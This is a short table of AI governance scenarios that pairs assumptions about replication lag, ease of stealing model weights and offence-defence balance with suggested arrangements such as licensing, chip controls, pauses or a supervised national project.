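| Lag before weaker states can build it | Theft | Attack or defence ahead | Arrangement that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Hard | Defence | Private companies under safety and security rules, with time to pause |
| Long | Hard | Attack | Licensed companies that withhold dangerous abilities while others build defences |
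| Long | Easy | Defence | Private companies with government help to reach SL4 or higher |
| Long | Easy | Attack | No dangerous training until security improves, then a few guarded sites, under government command if companies can't secure them |
| Short | Hard | Defence | Private companies, early access for defenders, and chip controls to gain time |
| Short | Hard | Attack | Licensed companies, strict chip controls and inspection abroad, with only a short pause |
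| Short | Easy | Defence | Private companies and heavy spending on defences, since secrecy gains little time |
| Short | Easy | Attack | A closely supervised national project if companies can't secure the weights, plus inspection and treaties abroad |
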